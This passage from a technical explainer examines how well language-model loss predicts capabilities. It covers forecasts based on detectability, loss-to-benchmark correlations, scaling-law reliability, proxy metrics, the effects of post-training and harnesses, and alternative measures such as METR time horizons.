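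*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) accounts for the limits of human judges with a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a person needs than a perfect judge to tell a model from a human. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) estimates this factor from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. Players were right 60 to 70 per cent of the time after about 30 to 50 tokens from each side, which implies 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Liu calculated that a perfect judge would get about 0.14 nats per token from a model trained with as much computing power as GPT-4, so the players were 5 to 14 times slower. The estimate is rough because the game used several different models and OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4.

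### A forecast from detectability

Barnett and Besiroglu worked at Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI. They used this relation to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Their method has four steps.

1. Choose a demanding task, such as writing a scientific paper, and estimate how long a text a model must write without an expert telling it from human work.
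2. Use that length and the slowdown factor to calculate the excess loss the model may have.
3. Use the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues to find the computing power that would bring the excess that low.
4. Estimate when developers could afford it, given trends in spending, hardware and algorithms.

The central assumption is that a model nobody can distinguish from an expert must be as competent as one, because any weakness would reveal the difference. But a model can match an expert's competence and still be distinguishable from one, just as a chess program can beat every grandmaster without playing like one. The method therefore gives an upper limit on the computing power needed, not a best guess.

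The inputs came mostly from the intuitions of Epoch's staff. From the 15th to the 85th percentile, the slowdown factor ranged from about 10 to 290 and the length from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens. The resulting distribution was wide enough to give some probability to amounts of computing power that developers had already used, so Barnett and Besiroglu had to correct for transformative AI not having arrived. In a companion post, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett put the upper limit at about 10^40 operations, with a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 using the algorithms of 2022. That estimate is 1.7 million to 170 billion times what DeepMind used for Gopher.

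Liu reached a more extreme result with the same formula, in which doubling the length takes roughly 100 times the computing power. With a slowdown factor of 10, GPT-4's imitation of human writing would last about 150 words. A scientific paper of 4,000 words would take two billion times GPT-4's computing power, which Liu priced at 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu concluded that the first AI with general human ability would not be a scaled-up GPT. The calculation supports this only if such an AI has to imitate human papers almost perfectly. If it only has to do good science in a recognisable style, it might need far less computing power.

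The forecast is also very sensitive to the estimate of irreducible loss. Liu calculates that a model can go undetected for 1,000 tokens only if its loss exceeds the irreducible loss by no more than 0.023 nats per token. If the irreducible loss is 1.69, as Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, a model at that limit has a loss of 1.713. If the true entropy is 1.67, the same model has an excess of 0.043 and goes undetected for only about 535 tokens. Lourie and colleagues found that estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely between separate samples of runs. If the true entropy is below the lowest loss a transformer can reach, a perfect judge would always detect the model after some finite length, however much computing power went into it. Nuño Sempere makes a broader criticism in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), calling the approach elegant but noting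 that the scaling laws have many degrees of freedom.

Another problem is that an expert judge who cannot check a proof may accept one that looks right but contains a fatal error. Fooling her shows only that the model is competent in the ways she can detect. The slowdown factor is based on the assumption that she misses the same share of every kind of evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed testing this by revealing text one word at a time and asking volunteers to stop when they were 90 per cent sure. Liu pointed out that the comparison needs the true probabilities of human text, which nobody has, and suggested asking people to tell two models apart instead.

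Barnett thought the most likely outcome was that the method would prove useless for forecasting. The relation between excess loss and length is much more secure than the forecast dates, because it follows from the definition of excess loss.

### Falls in loss that bring little ability

All these arguments show that a new ability may lower the loss only slightly, but it doesn't follow that a small fall in loss means a new ability. In each of the examples below, which use invented numbers, the loss falls by 0.0005 bits per character.

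| What the model learns | Bits saved each time | How often it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Which pronoun fits a name | 1 | Every 2,000 characters |
| The wording of a common cookie notice | 5 | Every 10,000 characters |
| An obscure postcode | 10 | Every 20,000 characters |
| A famous 200-character quotation by heart | 100 | Every 200,000 characters |

Branwen also considered this possibility. One of his reasons for doubt was that a model might learn only surface patterns and literal facts, and not how to reason.

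Changes in the training text can have the same effect. A commenter on Barnett's post asked what would happen if developers had already used all the scientific papers they could find. Training on more text from other fields might keep lowering the average loss without making a model any better at science. This would not be visible in the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues, which includes the number of tokens but not their content.

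Du and colleagues found that models with equal losses had nearly equal scores. But their models had all learned from the same mixture of text, so a given fall in loss probably reflected much the same learning in each. They cite a study by Shin and colleagues, which found that when the training text varied, models with low perplexity were not always good at learning from examples in the prompt.

Researchers can measure the loss separately on the tokens that test a particular ability to find out whether a model has learned it. When a model learns to match pronouns to names, its loss falls by a full bit on each of those choices. The drop is easy to see in a few hundred sentences that test this ability, but almost invisible in the average over a whole text.

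## How well loss predicts benchmark scores

Researchers have tested how well a model's average loss predicts its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks graded by the share the model solves. A useful prediction includes the expected score and the likely error. Published results range from a nearly straight-line relationship between loss and score to no visible trend. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers varied between models and the text they used to measure loss.

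### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

The best evidence that loss predicts scores comes from Huang and colleagues. They tested 31 public base models, of which 19 were general-purpose, nine were built for code and three for mathematics. They measured loss on recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, using the same 1,900-token window for every model. The benchmark questions fit within that window, so a longer one would have lowered some models' losses without improving their scores.

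The researchers compared each loss with the model's average score on benchmarks from the same area. Five benchmarks covered knowledge and common sense, three coding, and four mathematics.

| Area | Text used for the loss | Models in the fit | Correlation | Points gained per 0.05 bpc | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 19 | −0.935 | 7 | 1.9 |
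| Coding | Python code | 28 | −0.937 | 12 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | 19 | −0.953 | 13 | 3.1 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that the models lay exactly on a falling straight line. The typical error is the root mean square distance between the models' scores and the line. The points gained come from least-squares lines through the individual results that Huang and colleagues list:

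knowledge score = 56.5 − 139 × (loss − 0.593)

coding score = 30.7 − 241 × (loss − 0.297)

mathematics score = 33.1 − 253 × (loss − 0.457)

For a model with a loss of 0.57 on the web pages, the first line gives a score of 59.7, with a typical error of about 2 points. Forecasts for single benchmarks are often less accurate. The typical error was 5.5 points on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and 6.8 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

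Comparing two models is harder than forecasting one, because both forecasts have errors. Llama 2 13B had a loss of 0.581 and Mistral 7B had 0.605, so the line predicts a knowledge score 3.3 points higher for Llama, but Mistral scored 1.4 points higher. If the errors are independent, the typical error for a difference between two models is 1.9 × √2, or 2.7 points, which corresponds to 0.019 bits per character. The same calculation gives 0.023 for coding and 0.017 for mathematics. With a gap of about 0.02, the model with the lower loss should have the higher score roughly five times in six. With a gap of 0.005, the forecast is little better than chance.

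The text used to measure loss also has to suit the benchmark. The correlation was much weaker between mathematics scores and loss on web pages, and between knowledge scores and loss on code. For MMLU's exam questions, the correlation was −0.890 with loss on web pages and −0.930 with loss on a small collection of textbooks. The amount of text mattered less, since the correlation stopped improving at around three million characters.

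### Errors that run in families

Noise in the benchmark scores can't be the whole reason the models miss the line, although Huang and colleagues point out that rewording a prompt can shift a score by several points. On the five knowledge benchmarks, the typical errors were between 1.6 and 2.3 points. If these errors were unrelated, averaging the five scores would have cut the error to about 0.9, but it was 1.9. A model that scored above the line on one benchmark therefore tended to score above it on the others too.

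Some of these errors are common to a whole family of models. The three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all scored 2.6 to 2.9 points below the knowledge line. Perhaps their training text was unusually similar to the test pages, which would lower their loss without adding useful knowledge. Whatever the cause, a line fitted to the Llama 2 models alone would better predict the score of another model in that family.

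The errors were much larger for the three Qwen models, which scored 9, 12 and 15 points above the line fitted to the other models. Huang and colleagues had left them out of the mathematics fit because of the signs that Alibaba had trained them on benchmark questions. This was reasonable, since the evidence of leakage did not depend on their scores being high. However, the error of 3.1 points then applies only to models without leakage, and someone forecasting a new model's score may not know whether that model was trained on benchmark questions. The researchers also suspected that DeepSeek had trained its coding models on private data resembling two of the coding tests, but they could not check this and kept those models in.

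The format of the questions can matter even more. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues hid the answer options from the model and counted the option it gave the highest probability as its answer. Scores correlated much more weakly with loss in the usual format, where the model sees all the options and picks a letter.

| Model | Loss on web pages | MMLU, options hidden | MMLU, options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
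| Falcon 7B | 0.649 | 41.9 | 27.7 |
| Yi 6B | 0.638 | 45.8 | 64.0 |

The gap is 4 points with the options hidden and 36 with them shown. When the options are shown, Falcon scores barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so it may not have learned to match an answer to its letter. Huang and colleagues suspect that models such as Yi were overfitted to multiple-choice questions. Hiding the options makes the scores a better reflection of general knowledge, but their line therefore does not predict the MMLU scores that developers usually publish.

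### What the correlation does not show

A company that spends more on training usually gets a model with a lower loss and better benchmark scores. Anything else that grows with spending, such as the electricity used, would also correlate with scores. The correlation between loss and scores therefore doesn't show by itself that lowering a model's loss will raise its scores.

Some of the data suggest that more than size is involved. Among the seven general-purpose models with six or seven billion parameters, the correlation between loss and knowledge score was still −0.81, although seven models are too few for a precise figure. A better test is to compare one model before and after a change. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code. In the seven-billion-parameter version, the loss on Python fell from 0.354 to 0.268. The line predicts that a drop of this size would raise the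 coding score by 20.7 points, and the score rose by 18.9.

But a developer can change a model's benchmark score while hardly changing its loss. Huang and colleagues cite a report from DeepSeek in which adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised scores on multiple-choice benchmarks by more than 10 points but did not change performance on TriviaQA, where the model must write the answer itself. Loss can also change with little effect on the score, as when a model memorises stock phrases. Loss is a useful forecast of benchmark scores when a developer lowers it by ordinary training on broad text, but less so when the developer has specifically targeted either the loss or the score.

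A straight line also cannot fit every model, because scores cannot fall below zero or rise above 100. The coding line reaches zero at a loss of 0.424, so it predicts negative scores for models with higher losses. Falcon 7B, with a loss of 0.393, scored only 8.5. The true curve must flatten for weak models and again as scores approach 100. The average on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending for a short passage, was already above 80 per cent.

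Huang and colleagues studied only well-trained models because poorly trained ones gave noisy results. They acknowledge that their finding may not hold for abilities that have not yet appeared. The line can therefore estimate the score of a model similar to those in the sample, but it cannot predict when models too weak to do a task will start to succeed, which developers often want to know.

### Close fits on 18 tasks out of 46

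Developers often train a series of small models and hope to extrapolate from their results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested how often this should work by plotting scores against loss for 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024. They counted a task as predictable if its scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it.

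Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, met that standard. On the others, the scores were too noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, jumped in an S-shaped curve, or got worse as the loss improved. A different collection of tasks and models would give a different share, but this one included widely used benchmarks, so a developer cannot assume that a given task will be predictable.

Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that seemingly harmless changes altered the trends. Two groups had tested models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. As loss improved, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups used different prompts and model designs, and one offered fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

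Measuring the loss on different text can reverse a conclusion about which training data is better. Gadre's group trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, two large collections of mostly web text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared the models' scores at equal loss on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. RedPajama looked better when they measured the loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

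The likely reason is that RedPajama contains a fair amount of code and C4 very little. A model trained on RedPajama can reach a given loss on code while it is still fairly weak in English. A model trained on C4 has to be much stronger overall to reach the same loss, so it scores higher on a test that doesn't involve code. When the loss is measured on C4 instead, models trained on C4 reach a given loss more easily, so RedPajama looks better at the same loss.

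Bugs can also make scaling look strange. Lourie, Hu and Cho left out one benchmark because the testing software had shipped with wrong answers marked as correct.

### Equal loss and unequal skill

Another way to test the relation is to compare what models with the same loss can do. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) describes three cases in which such models differed. Models kept improving on other tasks after their loss had stopped falling. At the same loss, ordinary training gave better results than adversarial training, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

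All three differences appeared mainly when the loss was close to its minimum. At that point many settings of a network's parameters predict the training text about equally well, and the paper argues that the training method tends to arrive at settings that also work well on other tasks. Loss then predicts benchmark scores poorly, partly because it can barely vary.

More recent work on larger differences in loss seems to suggest the opposite. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on other texts and its scores on benchmark tasks. The training data determined this relation. Model size, training settings, the tokenizer and the choice between a transformer and Mamba, a network of a very different design, generally had little effect.

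Suppose a developer trains ten models of different sizes and designs on the same text, then plots their loss on web pages against their loss on science questions. By this account, the ten points should lie close to one curve. Models trained on different text would follow another curve, so they could be better or worse at science at the same web loss.

In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie and colleagues conclude that models trained on the same data should have equal abilities if they have equal loss. They checked this on several easy benchmarks, where the two transformer designs they were comparing fell on the same curve of score against loss. They warn that the relation no longer holds when the training data changes.

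Loss can be a good way to choose between model designs even when it is a bad way to forecast their scores. Suppose a task's score falls from 40 to 30 per cent as loss improves, then climbs to 70. If two designs trained on the same data both followed that curve exactly, a developer could use loss to choose the cheaper one. But someone who had tested only weak models would forecast a continuing decline. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that loss was a bad way to forecast scores on most tasks.

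Whether loss predicts scores is more disputed when models use different tokenizers. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) reports only weak and noisy correlations between bits per byte and task scores among trained models of this kind. Its extreme example is a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. This model always picks the first option on MMLU and scores 23 per cent, whatever its vocabulary. Yet its loss on the correct answers varies between 4.34 and 10 bits per byte, because the vocabulary determines both the number of bits per token and the number of tokens needed.

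A trained model is nothing like this, so the example shows only that bits per byte can change without any change in ability. The weak correlations are more relevant. They may be compatible with the finding of Mayilvahanan and colleagues if the compared models differed little in loss, because a small tokenizer effect could then hide the relation between loss and benchmark scores. Until someone tests this directly, slightly lower bits per byte is weak evidence that a model has better skills than one with a different tokenizer.

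### Why the results can all hold

The table sets out what each group varied. The differences explain most of the apparent conflict.

| Source | What differed between models | Loss measured on | What the loss had to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Nearly everything | New text matched to the task | Average score in an area | Close to a straight line |
| Lourie, Hu and Cho | Size and training data | Standard collections of text | Score on each task | Close fit for 39 per cent |
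| *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* | Training time, method or size | Pre-training task | Performance on other tasks | Differences at equal loss |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Size, design, tokenizer, data | Several texts | Loss on other texts and tasks | Data decide the relation |

Huang and colleagues compared models with very different training data, which should have scattered the points if the data determine how loss relates to benchmark scores. They avoided much of this scatter by measuring loss on outside text from the same area as the benchmarks. Training on more code, for example, makes a model better at programming and also lowers its loss on code, as happened with Code Llama. A developer's own validation loss is measured on text held back from its training collection. Each model is therefore tested on different text, and a company could lower its loss just by choosing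 more predictable training data.

Averaging over tasks can also hide irregular results. Gadre and colleagues found that the average error over many tasks followed the loss closely, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). Lourie, Hu and Cho later found many irregular tasks in the same data. An average score can improve steadily while some tasks get worse, which can badly mislead someone who cares about those tasks. If nine tasks each gain 4 points and a tenth loses 10, the average still rises by 2.6.

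Under favourable conditions, loss can predict benchmark accuracy well. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs with several model sizes and different ways of expanding the training set all fell on one curve of average accuracy against validation loss. For tasks on which small models were near chance, including GSM8K, the paper used the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy. Those results also fell on a single curve, but that curve does not predict the share of questions a model gets right.

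### Fitting scores directly to computing power

If developers want to know how a planned model will score, they can leave loss out of the calculation. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, fitted benchmark scores to training computation with the formula

−ln Q = A / C^α

where C is the computation, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Q is the score after correcting for guessing: it is 0 at chance and 1 when every answer is right.

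With an invented value of 0.3 for α, suppose a model has a Q of 0.5 on questions with four options, which is a raw score of 63 per cent. The formula then gives these scores:

| Computation relative to this model's | Q | Score with four options |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.06 | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.25 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 78% |
| 100 | 0.84 | 88% |

The curve is S-shaped, so it can describe the slow start and the levelling off that a straight line misses. It has no irreducible term because the researchers assumed that a model with unlimited computation would answer every question correctly. They note that mislabelled questions can make this impossible, and also give a version of the formula with a lower ceiling.

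The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the formula to the runs that used up to 6 × 10²¹ operations. They then predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as many. The average error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

Krajewski and colleagues also tried a two-stage forecast, which predicts the loss on correct answers from training computation and then the score from that loss. Its error averaged 4.4 or 4.7 points across the benchmarks, depending on the curve used for the second stage, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. The two-stage forecasts often fitted the smaller models well but failed on the larger ones. The researchers attribute this to errors in the first stage, which the second stage amplifies.

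This is a good reason to use the direct formula for a model that nobody has trained yet. It matters less for a model that already exists, because its loss can be measured, making the first stage unnecessary. The researchers found that the second stage worked well by itself, with the loss on correct answers accounting for over 95 per cent of the variation in scores.

The direct formula depends on the data as much as loss does. When the researchers trained on C4 alone, scores on general questions still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. The formula also needs runs that already score above chance. The researchers fitted it only to scores at least 5 points above chance, so it cannot predict when a task will first become possible. To use it, an outsider would need to know how much computation a model had used and have similar models for comparison, whereas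 anyone with access to the model's probabilities can measure loss.

### Proxy metrics from expert solutions

Another approach still measures prediction but changes the text and the measure. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models a written solution to a problem and recorded how well the models predicted each token. A model that can't solve the problem may still predict many of the right steps in the written solution.

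The researchers recorded ten quantities for each token, including the loss, the rank of the expert's token among the model's choices, and whether it was in the model's top five. They averaged each quantity using eight sets of weights, some of which emphasized rare tokens or places where the model was unsure. This produced 80 measures from one pass through each solution.

The first test was to rank 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The table gives the rank correlation with the models' true order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

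| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| Loss on expert solutions, weighted by the expert's probabilities | 0.33 |
| Best single proxy metric | 0.54 |
| Combination of three | 0.78 |
| Combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

The comparison slightly favors the proxy metrics, because the researchers chose and weighted them using the models' scores on four of the benchmarks, then tested them on the other two. Loss on web text was not fitted to benchmark scores. The models were also post-trained, which makes web text a doubtful test of them. Even so, 0.36 is a much weaker correlation than the −0.95 that Huang and colleagues found for base models. (The sign differs only because Patel and colleagues reversed the loss so that higher meant better.) The weighted loss did no better, so using relevant text was not enough by itself.

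The second test involved choosing between training collections, where loss is least reliable. The task was to rank 25 collections by how well a model with a billion parameters would score after training on each. Using models with as few as four million parameters, the best proxy metric ordered more than 85 per cent of pairs correctly, with about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's computation. Ranking the collections by the small models' own benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much computation as the proxy metric to reach the same accuracy.

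In the third test, Patel and colleagues forecast the final scores of one model, OLMo 3 7B, from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. Over ten benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with computation. But on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the error was 4.9 points with proxy metrics and only 0.1 with loss. On OpenBookQA, the error with proxy metrics was 6.9 points, while the forecast from computation was almost exactly right. Patel and colleagues describe the proxy forecasts as comparable even on the benchmarks where another method was more accurate, which seems too generous. Because the test used only one training run, some of these successes and failures are probably luck.

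Proxy metrics look promising for difficult reasoning tasks, where small models all score close to chance. But none of the 80 metrics worked best in every case, so users still need some benchmark scores to choose among them. Users also need good solutions to the tasks, and the researchers have not tested how quickly the forecasts worsen as the quality of those solutions falls.

### When to trust a forecast

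These rules follow from the results above. The figures apply to base models similar to the ones that Huang and colleagues tested.

1. If the training data are the same, use loss to choose between designs or settings, and check the choice on a few easy benchmarks.
2. If the training data differ, measure every model on the same new text, taken from the area that the benchmark tests.
3. Forecast an average over several benchmarks if possible. Expect errors of 2 to 4 points, and up to about 7 on a single benchmark.
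4. Treat two models whose losses are less than 0.02 bits per character apart as tied.
5. Forecast only within the range of losses already tested, and only for tasks on which the weakest models score clearly above chance and the strongest are well below 100 per cent.
6. For a larger model that nobody has trained yet, fit the scores to computation as well. If the two forecasts disagree, the gap between them is a better guide to the uncertainty than the error of either fit.

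Noise can hide a trend when the models are small. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that accuracy on single tasks varied considerably between saved versions of a model, while the loss on correct answers, in bits per byte, generally changed more smoothly. Averaging the scores of several saved versions should therefore make the fit more reliable.

Some failures have recognisable signs.

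| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A model scores far above the line on famous benchmarks | It trained on similar questions | Newly written questions of the same kind |
| Showing or hiding the options changes the score by 10 points or more | The score partly reflects practice with the format | Both formats, for every model |
| Two test texts put the models in a different order | Their training data differ | Text closer to the task |
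| All the models in a family miss the line by a similar amount | Their data or tokenizer shifts the relation | A separate line for that family |
| The loss falls but the score does not move | The score is at chance or near its ceiling, or the loss has not reached a threshold | The probability of right answers compared with wrong ones |

A close fit to the models already tested is weak evidence that loss will predict new scores. In the OLMo forecasts, every method fitted the early HellaSwag scores well, but the forecast from loss missed the final score by 9 points. A better test is to fit a line without the strongest model and see whether it predicts that model's score.

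## What the measure misses after post-training

The forecasts above apply to base models. Developers usually post-train a model before releasing it, and many released systems also call tools such as search engines and reason at length before answering. These additions can make a system more capable without lowering its loss on ordinary text, and post-training usually raises that loss.

### Why better answers can mean a higher loss

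Suppose three quarters of the forum posts answering an arithmetic problem give the right answer, and the rest all give the same wrong one. A base model whose probabilities match these shares has an average loss of 0.811 bits on the answer, as in the gray/grey example. If it answers by sampling from those probabilities, it is right 75 per cent of the time.

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Because probabilities add up to 1, other answers become less probable. Suppose this continues until the model gives the right result a probability of 99 per cent. It is now right 99 times in 100, but its average loss on the forum posts has doubled to 1.672 bits, because a quarter of the posts still contain the wrong answer and the loss on each of those is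 now 6.6 bits.

Training a model to write polite, orderly replies also raises its loss on human text, because it makes typos, insults and abrupt endings less probable, and these are common in human writing. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, which limits the rise in loss but doesn't prevent it.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports such a shift on mathematics problems. During reinforcement learning, the model's original solutions, both right and wrong, became less probable. Accuracy rose on problems the base model often solved and fell on those it rarely solved.

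When post-training narrows a model's range of answers, a higher score on single attempts can hide a loss of ability. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) cites a comparison in which base models beat their post-trained versions when each had many attempts at a problem. For example, a base model might have a 30 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems, while its post-trained version has a 95 per cent chance on six and no chance on the other four. With one attempt per problem, the post-trained version would score 57 per cent on average, against 30 for the base model. With 20 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve all ten, and the post-trained version would solve only six. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists several other studies in which post-training made output less varied.

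### Base and post-trained pairs

Huang and colleagues did not measure any fine-tuned models. They thought it worth testing whether a base model's loss predicts the scores of its fine-tuned version, and cited early evidence that covered only LLaMA models on mathematics.

Others have since measured the same models before and after post-training. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, tested two families on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code, encyclopaedia articles and academic papers. Their perplexities convert to these losses in bits per word:

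| Family | 7B base | 7B post-trained | 13B base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.30 | 3.80 | 3.13 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.29 | 3.67 | 3.13 |

Post-training raised the loss by 0.50 and 0.38 bits per word on average, whereas nearly doubling the number of parameters lowered it by only about 0.17. But the post-trained models did better on some features of dialogue and conversation.

In *Information Capacity*, Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) found a similar rise in newer models. They report an index that divides the bits a model saves per token by the logarithm of its computation. On a multilingual mixture of text, the index implies a loss of 2.61 bits per token for the base version of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B and 3.20 for the post-trained version, or 0.63 and 0.78 bits per byte. Yuan and colleagues attribute the larger rises in recent models to more advanced reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but the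 Seed-OSS comparison covers all of post-training, so it cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the other steps.

Some of the rise may come from overconfidence rather than lost knowledge. In another test, Yuan and colleagues sharpened the predictions of base models without training them, by dividing the raw score for each token by 0.7 before converting the scores to probabilities. This favours the most likely tokens but leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged. The loss of Qwen3-8B rose from 2.87 to 3.17 bits per token, about half the rise in Seed-OSS, even though the change removed no knowledge. Researchers could estimate this part of the rise by choosing the best divisor for a post-trained model on one text and then measuring its loss on another.

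The loss before post-training remains informative. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used chess to study both stages of training under controlled conditions. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the base model's loss predicted final performance well. The pattern was similar in mathematics, where versions of a billion-parameter language model with longer pretraining improved faster and ended up better. Those versions had also seen more text, so the mathematics result does not show that lower loss caused the improvement.

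### Different results from the same weights

A model's loss on a given text depends on its weights (its trained parameters) and the context it receives, but its score on a task also depends on how people run it. *Reasoning with Sampling* changed only the procedure for drawing answers from a base model. On tests of mathematics, programming and science, a single answer drawn this way was about as good as one from a version trained with reinforcement learning. The base model's weights, and therefore its loss, stayed the same.

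The software around a model, often called a harness, can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another, the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the standard harness.

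Longer reasoning does not explain the gap. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when the company kept its reasoning and compacted its conversations. News reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

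Bits per character could in principle include reasoning, if a model thought before predicting each token. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) trains models to do this, but reports the share of tokens they predict correctly, not their loss. The loss is harder to calculate because different chains of reasoning lead to different predictions. The probability of the next token x is

p(x) = Σ p(z) × p(x | z)

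where z runs over every chain the model might have written. There are far too many to add up, so a tester would sample some and average the probabilities they lead to. If one chain gives the true token 90 per cent and another gives it 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent and the loss is one bit. Averaging the two losses instead would give 1.74 bits, which is too high. The test would also be expensive, since the model might write hundreds of tokens of reasoning to predict one token of text.

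### What outsiders can measure

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave a predicted loss on its internal code. Outsiders could not repeat the measurement without the code and the model. To measure a model's loss, they need either its weights or an interface that returns its probability for every token of a text they supply. Probabilities for the model's own output are not enough, because the loss has to be measured on text that a person wrote.

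Even developers who release a model's weights may not release the base version. Yuan and colleagues could not properly evaluate OpenAI's gpt-oss, Microsoft's Phi-4 or some of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, because the developers had not released the base versions. Anyone can measure the loss of the released versions, but that loss would reflect the effects of post-training.

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, researchers can still study the text it writes. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, asked 18 models for essays and estimated their entropy at about 0.6 bits per word, compared with 0.72 for written American English. The lower figure is consistent with post-training making output less varied, but the evidence is weak. The estimates extrapolate from at most six symbols of context, some were negative, and the study did not compare base models with post-trained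 ones. At six characters per word, 0.72 bits per word would be only 0.12 bits per character, which is implausibly low for English. Even an accurate estimate of output entropy would not measure a model's loss on human writing.

### The Capabilities Index and the time horizon

Researchers now often track progress with measures that need no token probabilities. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. It jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks if enough other models' scores link those benchmarks. Unlike bits per character, it can reflect gains from post-training and reasoning. But it has the faults of its benchmarks, including leaked questions and differences between evaluation harnesses.

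METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes another measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For example, a model that completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the tasks come from three collections covering machine-learning research, software engineering and short computer tasks. The measure therefore reflects a model's ability to use tools and recover from mistakes, but it covers little work outside computing.

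| Measure | What testers need | Where it stops separating models |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per character | Token probabilities and new text | Near the source entropy, where differences are tiny |
| Capabilities Index | Scores on shared benchmarks | When the best models get nearly full marks on the hardest benchmarks |
| Time horizon | A working system and tasks that people have timed | When models complete most of the longest tasks |

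Loss is already changing slowly in some model families. Alibaba trained Qwen2 on about 7 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5, which has the same design, on 18 trillion. Yuan and colleagues found that the loss of the 72-billion-parameter version fell only from 2.518 to 2.507 bits per token. The time horizon has a more abrupt limit. If a model completes 90 per cent of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any of them, so testers have to extrapolate. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because somebody has to establish how long each one takes a skilled person.

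Loss is better suited than task-based measures to long historical comparisons. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software through which models call tools. But GPT-2's weights are public, so anyone can still measure its loss on a text written this year.

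### Scoring a whole agent in bits

In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) propose a measure that includes tools and still uses bits as its unit. A sender and a receiver share the model, its tools, a description of the task and a rule for accepting a result. The score is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to produce an acceptable result.

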